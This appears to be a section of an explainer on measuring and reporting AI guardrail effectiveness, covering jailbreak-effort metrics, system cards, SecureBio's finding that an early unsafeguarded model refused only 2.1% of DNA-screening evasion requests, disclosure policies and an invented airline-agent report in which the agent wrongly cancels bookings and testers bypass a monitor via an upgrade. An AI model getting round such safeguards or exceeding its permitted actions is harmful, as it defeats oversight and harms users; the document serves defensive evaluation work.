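Suppose a tester tries up to 20 strategies for each of ten harmful goals. Two goals succeed on the first strategy, one succeeds on the fifth, and seven never do. Survival(20) is therefore 70%, meaning the guardrail withstood the entire search for most of the goals. The successful searches took an average of 2.3 strategies, which makes the guardrail look weak because that average leaves out the seven goals that never succeeded.

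Anthropic's 30-hour figure has the same problem. It is the time one successful tester reported, while all testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system. They found one serious vulnerability, so the best estimate is one per 1,736 hours of testing, with a Poisson interval from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000. They found no universal jailbreaks, but by the rule of three, their rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours, or about one a week for a team of 15 working full time.

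A large total of testing hours can also consist of many short efforts. When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's first prototype, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, for rewards of up to $15,000. That is about 16 hours each, less than the 27 hours it later took on average to find a universal jailbreak for the separate input and output classifiers.

Hours depend on who is working, so Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in arithmetic operations instead. For each number of attempts n, they calculate R(n), the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by then, and C(n), the average computation it has used per request. Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve. To compare models, they use the computation at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests:

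C₀.₅ = the smallest C(n) for which R(n) ≥ 0.5.

If the attack never reaches half, C₀.₅ is infinite. A second measure, the average risk gained per unit of computation, can still distinguish between attacks in that case. On one model, neither of two attacks reached half, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

These measures can reveal differences that don't show up in a success rate. In a comparison of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, an attack that needs little compute succeeded within ten attempts on 99% of requests to the small model and 94% to the large one. But C₀.₅ for this attack was 2.8 times as high for the large model, and it was 20 times as high for an attack that needs much more compute and access to the model's parameters.

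That 20-fold increase probably exaggerates how much harder the large model is to break. Running it takes 14 times as much computation per token, and the team counts this as part of the attacker's effort. Much of the increase would therefore appear even if both models failed after the same number of attempts. For a model that attackers can reach only through a company's service, the price of the queries is a better measure of effort.

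A measurement of the effort needed to break a guardrail also applies only to the attack tested. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B lowered one attack's success rate within ten attempts from 98% to 75%, but raised another's from 36% to 67%. Even with a single attack, the effort needed to succeed on half the requests varied about fivefold between categories of harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks designed for a particular defence, which might have required less effort.

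The estimated dollar cost of finding a jailbreak depends on how efficiently the attacker is assumed to search. Timm and colleagues give two sets of prices, one for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply first and one for an attacker who runs the full test on every candidate. Neither set applies to someone who receives a finished jailbreak from another person. If finding a jailbreak costs $10,000 and 100 people share it, the average cost is $100 per person.

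## How effectiveness is reported and what a report should contain

Large AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested the model and its safeguards. Some cards now report specific failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a change log and a section on safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for reporting this plainly but describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

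A system card is more useful when it gives separate results for different kinds of attack, because a single combined score would hide a gap like the one GAO found between prewritten and improvised prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate sections on fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection. It also covers evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research.

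### Which version, with which safeguards

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave the independent evaluator SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model. One had its biology classifiers switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set that customers would get. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model helps people evade DNA order screening. In the versions with full safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request. With the classifiers off, the early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused 100% under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

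A report on the finished product alone would have shown 100% before and after the repair. The repair matters if an attacker gets past the classifiers, or if OpenAI turns them off for a vetted researcher. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from FAR.AI, argues that companies should always publish results with and without their safeguards. A knowledgeable model that refuses reliably may be safe behind a company's API, but not if someone steals the model and trains the refusals away.

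A report should clearly label results obtained with the safeguards off, because readers could otherwise seriously misread them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect the public product.

Anthropic's paper on Constitutional Classifiers++, by Cunningham and colleagues, discloses different things from SecureBio's report.

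| Question | Anthropic's paper | SecureBio's report on OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| What did they test? | Four classifier systems on named Claude models | One model with several sets of safeguards |
| Where was the threshold? | For two of the systems, at 0.1% refusals on a public collection of chats | At OpenAI's production settings, or with the classifiers off |
| How did they measure false alarms? | By refusals on real traffic, 0.05% for the newest system | With a benchmark that includes harmless biology questions |
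| How much effort went in? | An estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system | 18 days from first access to final report |
| What failed? | One serious vulnerability in the newest system | Refusals by an early version without classifiers |
| What access did outsiders have? | Paid testers attacked the protected model with Anthropic's questions | SecureBio chose its own methods and could test without safeguards |

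Anthropic's figures are better for estimating how often users get refused and how hard the system is to break. Eighteen days is a poor measure of effort because it leaves out how many people worked and how long each of them spent. SecureBio's report is better for showing what remains if one layer fails, and the company that made the model did not write it.

Outside evaluators are gaining more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

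The terms of access also affect later tests, because a developer that stores outside evaluators' prompts could train on them and spoil a private test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that Anthropic's outside evaluators used settings that prevent the company from storing their prompts.

### GovAI's recommendations

System cards are hard to compare because each developer chooses what to measure. In 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposed a remedy for one field in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Its seven recommendations ask developers to:

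- report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the false positive rate on harmless prompts;
- report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do;
- assess the safeguards for each major deployment configuration, and not once per model;
- specify how the safeguards will become stronger as the model gets more useful for biological misuse, even within one risk tier;
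- report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings;
- give vetted researchers a trusted-access programme;
- add other oversight wherever that programme relaxes the model's restrictions.

The second recommendation would make jailbreak counts more meaningful, because some attacks that bypass the guardrails also make the model's answers much worse, as two did in Anthropic's tests. Counting only bypasses would group these with attacks that leave the model's abilities intact.

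Some reporting by deployment already exists. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, has sections on safeguards and who gets access. The recommendation applies equally to ordinary applications. If the airline's agent runs on its website and in a travel agency's app, and only the website sends tool calls through the monitor, test results from the website don't apply to the app.

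Shared benchmarks can end up in guard models' training data, as may have happened with the public prompts in Young's study. Keeping part of a benchmark private would help prevent this.

GovAI concedes that its recommendations are incomplete. Current evaluations concentrate on the model's own safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI therefore sketches a framework that would combine results for all layers into "safeguard levels", to judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. Strong results for one layer could obscure the absence of another in a single level, though such a level would be convenient for buyers. For example, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra might have earned a high level because its refusals were perfect with the classifiers on.

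### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards (Timm et al.) with its leaderboard in July 2026. The standard defines a set of attacks that a frontier model should withstand. No known or easily discovered attack from this set should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already use, so a model that fails has a weakness its developer could have fixed with published methods. Passing shows only that the model withstood the attacks in the set, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that such a model "is not certified secure".

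A model can pass the standard and still be unsafe. The standard covers only harms involving weapons and hacking, and it leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests in a field falls just below the leaderboard's threshold, so it would not be counted. Because the standard is based on existing defences, it also would not expose a weakness that every developer had neglected, though FAR.AI plans to make it stricter over time.

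FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The standard seems well suited to ruling out bids, but governments would need other evidence to choose between the models that pass, including how often each one refuses legitimate work.

### Two public trackers

Buyers can also consult trackers that test many models in the same way. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the safety index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. The security company Gray Swan runs another tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table compares the index with Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse.

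| | Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Refusals of harmful requests combined with answers to harmless ones | Chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards |
| Better result | Higher | Lower |
| Test items | Four public evaluations and one of its own | Private |
| Harms | Includes weapons, hacking, self-harm and child safety | Chemical or biological weapons |
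| Model or filter? | The score covers the service as a whole; the launch article also looks at API and model refusals separately | The overview gives one break rate per model, without a split |

Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the best score. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. If, for illustration, refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused 96% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score (2 × 96 + 90) / 3 = 94, and one that refused everything would score 67. On Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks, a model that refused everything would get 0%, the best possible score.

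The scores therefore can't go into one ranking. In November 2026 Gray Swan gave GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of a break on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Subtracting these figures from 100 would not make them comparable with scores on the other index, because the requests and attacks differ and Gray Swan's figures don't cover harmless requests.

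Even the Artificial Analysis index tests closed and open models under different conditions. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters, and runs open models without any safety classifier. This fairly reflects what a determined attacker can use, since someone who downloads a model can leave out the filter. But a company that runs an open model behind a good guard model would probably be better protected than the model's index results indicate.

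Neither tracker helps the airline much. Its agent's worst mistakes involve refunds, which neither tests.

### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now require developers of the most capable models to publish some of this information. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025. The other is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that sign it will meet parts of the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI interprets its duties under both.

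Under California's act, OpenAI publishes a framework that documents how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. It also publishes transparency reports with the results for each covered model, and it reports certain critical safety incidents to the authorities.

Under the EU Code, OpenAI publishes a summary of its safety framework and documents its risk assessments and safeguards in a report on each model. It must keep each report up to date. OpenAI will reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for instance by further training, riskier uses or a serious incident. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

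OpenAI's six-month review can miss risks from new jailbreaks. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, but a new jailbreak can make an unchanged model less safe. OpenAI's examples of reasons to reassess a model don't include new jailbreaks either, although a serious one could presumably count.

OpenAI's account of the two regimes mentions no duty to publish a classifier's false positive rate or the number of hours testers spent. A company could apparently comply with a general description of its safeguards, though much will depend on how regulators apply the rules. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its act will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. Both regimes target model developers, so an airline that only builds an agent on someone else's model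 would probably have no reporting duty under either.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Anthropic says some safety information should stay private because it could help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show outside evaluators the details and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators, so their independence matters.

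How much a detail helps an attacker depends on the mechanism. Knowing the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule doesn't let a passenger change the booking time in the database. But if the airline reveals that refunds below $500 need no human approval, a fraudster can ask for $499 to avoid review. Publishing a classifier's false positive rate helps an attacker very little, but a working jailbreak prompt can be used immediately. FAR.AI published its success rates and shared the full transcripts only with the companies concerned.

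Publishing a ranking also shows attackers which product is weakest. But an attacker with a few hundred dollars could have found the weak models in FAR.AI's test without the ranking, and most customers could not, so publication probably helps defenders more in that case.

Secrecy can also hide flaws that a company has already been told about. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how hard it is for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Of the frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route. For weapons-related jailbreaks, researchers must join a bounty programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept grading by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose even resolved flaws without the company's consent.

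Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, with evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies avoid answering because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

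Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing and covers only jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and limit confidentiality to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, alert every affected company at once and publish statistics on how quickly companies fix flaws. Software security has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI,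 a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

Gleave leads FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks and tests models for developers, so both have a professional interest in better terms for testers. But the delay they propose before publication would give companies time to fix a flaw, and the need for that time is the main argument for secrecy. A permanent ban on discussing fixed flaws is much harder to defend on safety grounds.

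### A report for the airline agent

Readers learn almost nothing from a company's statement that "our system has guardrails." The statement would be true even if the guardrail only logged violations, or if it covered the website but not the app. PocketOS could have made the same statement about a coding agent with rules in its prompt.

The table is an example of a more useful report. The airline and all the figures are invented.

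| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent may cancel a reservation only if the passenger has flown no part of it and one of these applies: they booked in the last 24 hours, the ticket is business class, the airline cancelled the flight, or insurance covers the reason. |
| Mechanism | Rule monitor 2.3 checks each cancellation call against the booking database and blocks it if the record fails to load. An employee decides whether insurance covers the reason. |
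| Coverage | All cancellations by the chat agent, on the website and in the app. The October log has a verdict for each of the 11,304 cancellations in the database. Telephone staff use another system. |
| Test of forbidden cancellations | 600 different scripted conversations on a copy of the live system. With the monitor off, the agent wrongly cancelled in 48 (8%, 95% interval 6% to 10%). With it on, it did so in none (95% upper limit 0.5%). |
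| Test of permitted cancellations | 1,000 different scripted conversations. The monitor blocked 6 (0.6%, 95% interval 0.2% to 1.3%), all because a record failed to load. An employee completed them. |
| Outside test | Two specialists spent 40 hours trying to get a forbidden cancellation and succeeded once, by upgrading to business class first. The monitor now ignores upgrades made in the previous 24 hours. Another 20 hours produced no success. |
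| Known gaps | Flight records can be ten minutes out of date. Passengers can lie to the employee about their health. Nobody tested languages other than English. The monitor does not check compensation payments. |
| Date | Tests from 2 to 20 November 2026; report of 27 November 2026 |
| Retest | After any change to the model, the tools, the policy or the monitor; after any confirmed wrongful cancellation; otherwise by 27 May 2027 |
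| Reporting a flaw | Anyone can write to the security team, which replies within five working days. Reporters may publish after a fix or after 90 days. |

The airline should also keep the records behind these entries so that an auditor can check them. MLCommons lists datasets, configurations, run logs and grader versions as the records its benchmark produces for this purpose. The public version can leave out the testers' exact prompts.

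A manager can use the report to estimate what will happen in practice. If 12,000 passengers a month ask for a cancellation they are entitled to, the monitor will send about 72 of them (plausibly between 24 and 156) to an employee. If another 2,000 ask for a cancellation they are not entitled to, the agent would wrongly grant about 160 without the monitor and probably no more than 10 with it.

These estimates depend on real conversations resembling the scripted ones. The outside test is more relevant to passengers who try to trick the agent. Its testers had no success in twenty hours, but that result is still compatible with skilled testers finding a new trick about every seven hours.
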